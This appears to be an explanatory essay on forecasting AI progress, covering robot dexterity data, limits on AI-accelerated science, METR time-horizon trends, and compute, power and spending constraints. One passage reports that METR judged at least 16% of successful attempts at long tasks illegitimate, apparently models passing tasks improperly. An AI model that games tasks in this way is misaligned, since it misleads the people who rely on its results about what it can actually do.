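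This plan depends on the kind of simulation that Goldberg considers unreliable. Both expect learning to produce general-purpose robots eventually, so they disagree mainly about how soon and by what route. Vedder's view would gain strong support if a robot practiced a job involving delicate contact, such as plugging in a cable, only in simulation and then did it reliably in many real rooms. If robots kept improving in simulation but not in reality, Goldberg's slower route would look better.

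Rodney Brooks's more basic objection is that developers are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that the great successes of machine learning all relied on earlier technology for capturing the right signal. Speech recognition builds on methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image recognition starts with pixels arranged as the eye would see them, and language models start with writing. People have never developed a comparable way to record, store and play back touch.

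Touch provides a great deal of information. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Brooks, whose company makes wheeled warehouse robots, expects humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity to remain unprofitable for more than ten years.

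The match experiment shows that touch helps a lot, but the woman did eventually light the match. People who use hand-held grippers can also feel objects through the tool, so their movements reflect what they felt even if the recordings don't include it. A model might learn some good habits from those movements. Xiaomi's model uses images, instructions and the robot's own position. After about ten hours of practice data, it refilled a printer with paper in 7 out of 10 attempts. With four times as much data it managed 6 out of 10, but ten attempts are too few for that difference to mean anything. Google's trouble with five-fingered hands fits Brooks's argument, but such hands are also harder to control than grippers.

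Researchers could test the importance of touch directly by training two models on the same recordings, one with touch readings and one without. Brooks describes a glove from an MIT group, with a robot hand attached, that could help by recording touch along with the wearer's finger movements. If only the model with touch kept improving at jobs like lighting a match as the recordings grew, that would support Brooks. If the model without touch caught up, touch data would be less important than he thinks.

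Some developers care more about what their data contains than how many hours they have. Generalist, which has one of the largest collections, concluded from its own experiments that quality and diversity matter more than volume. Xiaomi's team likewise complains that teleoperation data is repetitive and covers too few tasks and places. This could explain why a million hours of video or 22 years of package sorting doesn't produce a general-purpose robot. Most scaling tests can't separate the effects of volume and diversity, because adding hours usually adds new homes and tasks too. Researchers could separate them by keeping the hours fixed and changing only the number of homes. If 10,000 hours from 5,000 homes produced a better robot than 100,000 hours from 50, developers should take their grippers to new places rather than record more in the old ones.

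## Does the pace of the outside world limit how fast AI can improve?

A faster chip lets a robot plan its next movement sooner, but a wet shirt still takes just as long to dry. Much of what an AI system could learn about the world comes from events that faster computing can't speed up, so speeding up a system's thinking a thousandfold may not speed up its learning as much.

### Faster thought in the same world

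Marcus Hutter helped write the definition of intelligence as achieving goals in many environments. His later paper, *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing power grows very rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises far beyond the human level.

Hutter imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world. If the computer gets faster, the programs and their surroundings speed up together, so the programs notice no change. An experiment that took one simulated day still does. If the programs could see the real world, it would seem to slow down, but the people in it would not seem less intelligent.

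It makes more difference if only the agent or only its environment speeds up. Take an imaginary agent that does 100,000 steps of thinking a day and makes 100 observations:

| What becomes ten times faster | Observations per day | Steps of thinking per observation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1,000 |
| Agent and environment | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Agent only | 100 | 10,000 |
| Environment only | 1,000 | 100 |

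A faster agent can think harder about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it gains information no faster than before. Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much an agent can do with limited information. If the environment speeds up instead, the agent is better informed but has less time to think about each observation.

In some environments, extra speed doesn't help. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can't get better by thinking faster. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take far too much computation, so more speed still helps. Hutter doubts that humans are close to the best possible performance in the real world, but he can't rule it out.

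Speed and intelligence are hard to separate completely, because reasoning models often score much higher on benchmarks when they reason for longer. But benchmark questions usually include nearly everything needed to answer them. No amount of reasoning can establish whether a new drug damages the liver if the necessary observations don't exist yet.

### How much does waiting cost?

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, describes programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. The same arithmetic works for a research project:

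speedup = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Here w is the share of the project's original time spent waiting for physical results, and s is how many times faster AI makes everything else. Even if the rest of the work takes no time, the speedup can't exceed 1/w.

| Share of time spent waiting | Other work 10 times faster | Other work 100 times faster | Other work instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
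| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

A ten-month project might involve nine months of thinking and one month of waiting for experiments. Making the thinking ten times faster cuts the project to 1.9 months, saving more than eight months. Making the thinking ten times faster again saves only about 25 days. After the first speedup, waiting takes up more than half the project, so faster experiments would help more than faster thinking.

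The formula assumes that the amount of waiting is fixed and that nobody can do useful work in the meantime, so it is most accurate when each step depends on the result of the one before.

### From proofs to drug trials

Mathematics involves almost no waiting, because a program such as Lean can check a formal proof on an ordinary computer. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that automatic checking removed a critical bottleneck in mathematics, and that other sciences will speed up at different rates depending on how well they can automate their own checking. Programming is similar when tests can show whether the code works. AI has settled famous mathematical problems, but Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that drug discovery has not sped up nearly as much. The ease of checking results helps explain the difference.

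Even computational fields have some physical work. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) combines data from 207,000 research sessions with scenarios for how much AI could speed up research. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, current AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every non-physical step could raise it 15- to 16-fold. If Amdahl's law applied exactly, that ceiling would mean that 6 or 7% of the work in these fields is physical. Anthropic's report presents the output figures as scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts.

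Protein design involves more waiting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced in November 2026 that general-purpose models could design proteins using reasoning and code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets, but only about 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). The designs had to be made and tested to find out which ones worked. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude designed binding proteins as well as or better than leading human experts, and also notes that checking results in the life sciences is more complex and expensive.

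A protein that binds its target still needs much more work before it can become a medicine. Drugs typically take 10 to 15 years to develop, and only about one candidate in ten succeeds. If human trials take half of a 12-year program, the program would still take six years even if every other step were instant.

AI can shorten parts of a trial too. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests using it to search health records for suitable patients. Suppose a trial spends 18 months recruiting and then follows the last patient for a year. Instant recruitment would cut the trial from 30 months to 12. The remaining year is much harder to remove, because the trial is meant to find out what the drug does over a year.

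### More ideas than experiments

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years toward later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

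Amdahl's law predicts this, but a growing backlog doesn't mean science is slowing down. Suppose a laboratory has 20 ideas a year and tests 10 of them, so its backlog grows by 10 a year. If AI doubles both numbers, the backlog grows by 20 a year even though the laboratory tests twice as many ideas. The survey also measures scientists' impressions rather than their output, and Hall notes that recruiting through online panels may have brought in too many frequent AI users.

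Checking AI's work uses up some of the time that AI saves. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its outputs. For someone who saves seven hours a week, that is more than an hour and three-quarters.

Scientists also use AI most for tasks that may not limit their progress. In Anthropic's data, they mainly used Claude for data analysis and writing, and much less for the tasks they rated most important, generating ideas and collecting data. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. They warn that gains on some tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. Even so, 98% of the users they surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

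### Getting more from each day of waiting

The amount of waiting isn't completely fixed. Suppose a chemist knows that a reaction works at the highest of 1,000 temperatures and wants to find the lowest at which it works. Each test takes a day. The table shows the maximum number of tests and days each approach could need.

| Approach | Tests | Days |
|---|---|---|
| One reactor, trying each temperature in order | 999 | 999 |
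| One reactor, always testing the middle of the remaining range | 10 | 10 |
| Ten reactors, spread evenly over the remaining range | 30 | 3 |
| 999 reactors | 999 | 1 |
| One reactor, after a simulation narrows the range to 30 temperatures | 5 | 5 |

Choosing better tests makes the biggest difference here, cutting 999 days to 10. In Hutter's analysis, this is the benefit of more thought per observation. AI already helps with such choices. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts' results on AI research tasks with less than half the computing power, and Anthropic's *Accelerating scientific research* describes laboratories that use Claude to help decide which experiments to run. Better choices could matter even more in medicine. If two candidates in ten survived instead of one, the same number of development programs would produce twice as many drugs, although each drug would take just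 as long.

But a yes-or-no test can at best halve the possibilities, so even a perfect chemist with one reactor may need 10 tests. Finding the answer sooner takes more reactors, more informative tests or prior knowledge of where to look.

Running tests in parallel works well when they don't depend on one another. If each protein design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 26 designs at once has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. Some targets are harder and may need many more designs. Shortening the work can also require many more tests. In the table, going from 10 days to one takes about 100 times as many, and adding reactors can't reduce the time below a day.

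Machines have an extra advantage in that copies of the same model can share what they learn. A thousand robots could together collect almost three years of experience in a day, so the model isn't limited to what a single agent can observe. But none of the robots would see in that day how a hinge wears out over three years.

Many experiments are also hard to automate. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can handle only limited kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. The laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

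A good simulation can remove some of the waiting. If a project spent half its time waiting and simulation replaced nine-tenths of that, the maximum speedup would rise from 2 times to 20 times. Go was an ideal case for AlphaZero because the rules describe the game completely, which makes a simulated game equivalent to a real one.

Biology has no such rulebook. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* acknowledges that computer-only tests of protein models are often of limited value, because it is unclear whether better scores lead to proteins that are more useful in practice. In the chemist's example, the search would fail if the simulation excluded the right temperature. More complex experiments need more complex simulations, and the data to build those are hard to get. Researchers often have to run many real experiments before a simulation can replace any, just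 as roboticists need real measurements of friction and contact. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) adds that simulations still take time, energy and computing power.

### Does AI research have to wait?

Hutter quotes an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that progress might become infinitely fast. Suppose researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. Once AI systems do the research, each doubling still takes two years' worth of work, but the systems run on the computers they have just improved, so they finish each doubling in half the time of the one before. The first takes two years, the second one year and the third six months. The total never exceeds four years, so computers would become infinitely fast within that time.

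The argument fails if part of each doubling can't speed up. Suppose six months of the original two years go to making and installing the new chips. The first four doublings then take 2 years, 1.25 years, 10.5 months and about 8 months, and later ones approach six months without reaching it. Computing speed ends up growing about fourfold a year, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

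Six months is only an illustration, and the wait might shrink. Hutter expects AI systems to design better factory machines, which then build still better ones. If each generation cut the manufacturing time by the same percentage, the total time would again be finite in theory, although Hutter thinks the laws of physics would probably prevent a literal singularity.

Algorithms can improve without new factories. Hutter thought an intelligence explosion was implausible on a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms, but he gave no calculation. Some later estimates of the returns to research effort suggest that software progress could keep accelerating on existing chips, if experiments don't become a bottleneck.

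AI researchers have to wait for models to train, though not for cells to grow or patients to recover. They can try an idea on a small model in a day or two, but finding out whether it still helps at full scale can take a training run of several months.

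## When is it justified to extend these trends into the future?

Forecasts that AI will keep improving with more computing power usually combine two extrapolations. One extends past growth in compute, which assumes that companies can keep getting enough chips, electricity, money and time. The other extends the past relationship between compute and capability, which assumes that more compute will keep producing better models and that data and algorithms will keep improving too. Either extrapolation can fail without the other. If chip production stalled, for example, better algorithms could still improve models for years.

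### Has progress in capability sped up?

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. The researchers fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date and measured how far off its predictions were over the next six months. Then they added the next result and repeated this. Testing on later data matters because a flexible curve can match the past closely and still predict badly.

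On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for models without reasoning. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upward also predicted well, so the results support a speedup but don't show whether progress is still getting faster.

WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line fit its data best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. The three measures that showed faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

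The test also benefited from hindsight. Epoch AI chose its eight curves in 2026, after reasoning models had arrived. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to draw a second line. A forecast that extended the pace of models without reasoning, 6 ECI points a year, would have been 16 points too low after two years, because Epoch AI measured 14 points a year once reasoning models arrived. If 5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the forecast length of tasks that models can do would have been too low by a factor of nine.

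Even the date of the change is uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put it in April 2024, with the pace rising from about 8 points a year to 15. That is five months before the first reasoning models, so those models may not fully explain the change.

The top ECI score is now 174, according to Globaia, up from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI scores OpenAI's o1 at about 143 in December 2024. If the top score had risen 14 points a year from there, it would reach about 169 in November 2026, so the newest models are slightly ahead of the trend.

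A model can be ahead of the trend without the trend getting faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Todd considered four explanations for the strong results of Anthropic's Mythos Preview: chance, an unusually large training run, general skills that help with long tasks of every kind, and AI's own contribution to research. Todd thought the first two were the most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A company that increases its training compute that much at once gets some of its future progress early, and it can't easily do the same again for the next model. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, mostly thanks to AI, which makes AI's contribution to research a more plausible explanation than it was in the spring.

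### How reliable is the time horizon trend?

METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, then measured 14 models again on the updated set. The yearly growth in the last column follows from the new doubling times.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
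|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 196-day figure for the new tasks includes old measurements of the earliest models. On the new tasks, one version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% shorter than previously measured, while GPT-5's was 55% longer. These changes made the trend steeper, even though the models were the same.

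The starting year of the trend makes an even bigger difference to the forecast. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes. After another year of growth, the horizon would be 18 hours at the rate since 2019, 34 hours at the rate since 2023, and 85 hours at the rate since 2024.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra had to choose among these rates to forecast the horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, after METR had estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

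METR's November update supports that judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about eight times the horizon METR first measured for Opus 4.5 eleven months earlier. The old seven-month trend would have given only a threefold increase. The two measurements come from different sets of tasks, so the match with a 3.6-month doubling time is approximate.

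Measurements at these lengths are also very uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. Cotra reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR reviewed successful attempts at tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. ErnestScribbler points out that the measured doubling time could also be biased if METR assigned its harder tasks to more skilled people, and outsiders don't have the data to check.

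METR's case for an exponential curve is that it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that there was no sign of a slowdown. But an S-shaped curve looks exponential at first. On a standard S-curve, the shortfall from pure exponential growth is

shortfall = current level / ceiling

At 10% of the ceiling, the curve is only 10% below the exponential. Individual horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two or more, so a slowdown might not be visible until models were near half the ceiling. METR acknowledges that small differences in the early data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The past trend therefore can't rule out a limit a few doublings away, although nobody has identified one.

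Some forecasters instead expect growth in horizons to speed up. They argue that a model that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should also be able to work for several months. One reader of Todd's article replied that being able to finish a multi-week task doesn't make a junior programmer ready to lead a project that takes years. Longer tasks may need new skills as well as more persistence.

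### When would one training run need every chip?

Training compute has grown fivefold a year, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total chip capacity also grows 2.5-fold, the largest training run needs twice as big a share of it each year. A run that uses 5% of the capacity today would need 10% in a year, 20% in two years and 80% in four. It would need all of it after

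log(100/5) / log(5/2.5) ≈ 4.3 years

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, they could have done 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months, a hundred times the training compute of Grok 4. A run that started with 1% of the world's capacity would need all of it after 6.6 years, and halving the starting share would add only one year.

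But some of the growth in training compute comes from longer runs, which don't require more chips. The length of leading runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Without that growth, training compute would grow 5/1.4 ≈ 3.6-fold a year. Chip capacity may also be growing faster than 2.5-fold a year, since Epoch AI estimates that the total stock tripled in 2025. The table combines these possibilities.

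| Yearly growth in the computing speed a run uses | Yearly growth in world chip capacity | Years from a 5% share to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 2.5-fold | 4.3 |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 5.9 |
| 3.6-fold | 2.5-fold | 8.4 |
| 3.6-fold | 3-fold | 17 |

Longer runs can add to growth only up to a point. Suppose a model has to be ready by a certain date. The effective compute that a fixed budget buys is proportional to

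T × e^(−gT)

A longer training run has more time to compute, but it has to start earlier, with worse technology. The best length in years is 1/g, where g is the combined annual rate of improvement in chips and algorithms. Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and chips provide 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. This gives g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4, so the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

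If training runs keep lengthening at their recent rate, they will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. The limit is soft because, by the formula, a 12-month run achieves only about 6% less than an 8.6-month run, though an 18-month run achieves 30% less.

After that, developers can either let the growth of training compute slow to about 3.6-fold a year or keep it at fivefold by adding chips faster. If they add chips faster, one run would need the whole world's capacity within about four to six years, as the first two rows of the table show.

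In practice the limit arrives sooner, because companies also need chips for experiments and customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 for all purposes, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. Leading companies can therefore grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that, they can't grow much faster than the world's supply of chips.

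### Power and money

The world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that this would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase. Their share is around 390 terawatt-hours a year, or an average of 44 gigawatts.

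The power capacity of OpenAI's data centers grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it would reach 51 gigawatts by the end of 2028, more than the projected increase for all AI facilities through 2030. Chips do more arithmetic per watt each year, so OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year while its power capacity tripled. But this efficiency gain is far too small to keep compute growing at that rate if power capacity can't keep tripling.

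The agency's projection could be too low, since it assumes existing policies. The agency also lists obstacles already slowing construction, including delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support.

Near-term forecasts of compute are easier because a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so much of what will open by late 2028 is already under construction or planned. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has computing power equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. This means the computing power of the largest site grows about 2.2-fold a year, which is too slow to keep training compute growing fivefold, or even 3.6-fold, a year unless developers spread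 each run over more sites or use a larger part of each one.

Money may be the tightest limit. Epoch AI expected yearly spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the leading companies use most of the world's AI chips, quadrupling their compute each year would require more than doubling that spending each year. If spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

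Revenue from AI could pay for part of this. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Demand for AI has also pushed up the price of compute, which Todd says usually falls about 30% a year but rose about 30% in four months. Higher prices encourage chipmakers to expand, but for now each dollar buys less compute.

*AI in 2030*, an earlier report by Epoch AI for Google DeepMind, was more optimistic about the rest of the decade. It concluded that developers could probably overcome the potential bottlenecks it examined. The two views are compatible if the sharpest slowdown comes around or after 2030. A slowdown wouldn't stop progress, because even constant spending would add better chips every year.

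### What happens to capability if compute slows?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, developed a model to answer this question. It starts from the fact that compute and time horizons both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, and it makes three main assumptions:

- The time horizon depends on effective compute.
- Algorithms improve through experiments, so their long-run growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of experiment compute.
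- Training and experiment compute grow at the same rate.

Together, these make the logarithmic growth rate of horizons proportional to that of compute. If compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, its logarithmic growth rate would halve, and a seven-month doubling time for horizons would become fourteen months.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which includes models of several sizes trained with the same methods. Across about four orders of magnitude of training compute, the relationship between compute and horizon was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, with each tenfold increase in compute multiplying the horizon by about 2.8. The line leveled off a little at the top, partly because the larger Llama models were trained on too little text for their size.

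If the growth of compute slows from about 2028, as in OpenAI's spending forecasts, the model predicts that a one-month horizon at 50% reliability will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it will arrive seven years later than the simple trend predicts. The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown.

Horizons have already grown faster than the starting trend. If they are now about a work week and double every 3.6 months, they will reach a work month around the middle of 2027, about two years earlier than even the projection with no slowdown. Horizon growth has sped up more than compute growth, which is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality between them. Gains from reasoning and early reinforcement learning could explain this, and some of those gains may be impossible to repeat.

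The model also rules out AI speeding up its own development, because it treats experiment compute as the only limit on better algorithms. With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could change the result much more. If METR is right that AI has already sped up Anthropic's progress, capability could keep growing quickly for some time after compute slows. But if the leveling off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays will be much longer than in the main forecast. The conclusion that slower compute growth would hold back capability is more reliable than any of the dates.

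### Earlier predictions of a slowdown

CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, reported some years ago that growth in the compute used for the largest models appeared to be slowing. It also expected sharply diminishing returns from larger training budgets. Raising a budget from $10 million to $100 million had increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%. CSET extrapolated that $1 billion would raise the share only to about 80%, and $1 trillion to 90%.

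Growth in training compute didn't slow for long. Epoch AI's trend of fivefold growth a year covers the whole period since 2020. CSET's observation had some basis, though, because many of the best models after GPT-4 used little more compute than it did. Growth in the supply of computing power from new chips has also slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since. Few compute figures are available for recent models, so a new slowdown could be hard to see.

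The capability forecast had a different weakness. It assumed that only the budget would change. CSET noted in its report that record scores already exceeded its projections because people had found better ways to use existing models. Reasoning and reinforcement learning later raised scores much further. Diminishing returns from one method don't imply diminishing returns overall if researchers keep finding new methods.

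Forecasters have also overestimated growth. Kurzweil assumed that growth would keep accelerating and overestimated computing power about a thousandfold, while Moravec extended a steady price trend and correctly predicted the decade in which hardware would reach his target. Today's warnings of a slowdown could still be right, because they rest on different evidence from CSET's. CSET inferred a slowdown from a recent pattern in the data, whereas today's warnings are based on a comparison between the number of chips that training runs would need and the number that exist, which no company can exceed.

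### What makes an extrapolation sound?

An extrapolation is easier to justify if a known mechanism produces the trend. Scaling laws provide one for pretraining loss, but there is no equally good explanation of why time horizons should double at a constant rate. Researchers can measure the doubling, but they can't say in advance which skills an 80-hour task will require that a 40-hour task doesn't.

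The inputs behind the trend must also be able to keep growing. Compute can plausibly do so for the next two years, because companies are already building the data centers. Fivefold growth through the mid-2030s is much less plausible, because a single training run would by then need more chips than the world is likely to have. A forecaster who still expects capability to grow at the same pace has to identify what will make up for the missing compute, such as better algorithms from AI researchers.

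A third test is whether a trend predicts data it wasn't fitted to, but success supports a forecast only as far ahead as researchers have tested. Epoch AI checked its curves against results up to 12 months ahead and relied mainly on the six-month predictions. Even over such short periods, a new method such as reasoning can change the slope. A five-year forecast therefore needs a much wider range than one fitted line suggests, to allow for both a new method and a shortage of chips.

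Finally, the measure has to reflect the ability being forecast. Progress can differ even between subjects that are easy to test. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on a mathematics version of the ECI and 164 on a software version. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 on the software version, although Astra scored higher overall.

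Ordinary work is harder still to predict from benchmarks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Their successors lead the ECI, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

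Naam found an even larger gap between benchmark forecasts and the companies' own records. Extrapolating from ECI scores gave the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its internal work, which works out to about 12 minutes. The internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted.

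Critics have objected that some real tasks may be impossible, which would distort the comparison. If more than a fifth of a company's tasks were impossible at every length, no model could reach 80% reliability. But tasks that were always impossible wouldn't by themselves explain why the gap widened over those months. Forecasts of how much work AI will take over inside a company should therefore start from the company's own success rates over time, and use the benchmark trend only to the extent that the two have moved together.
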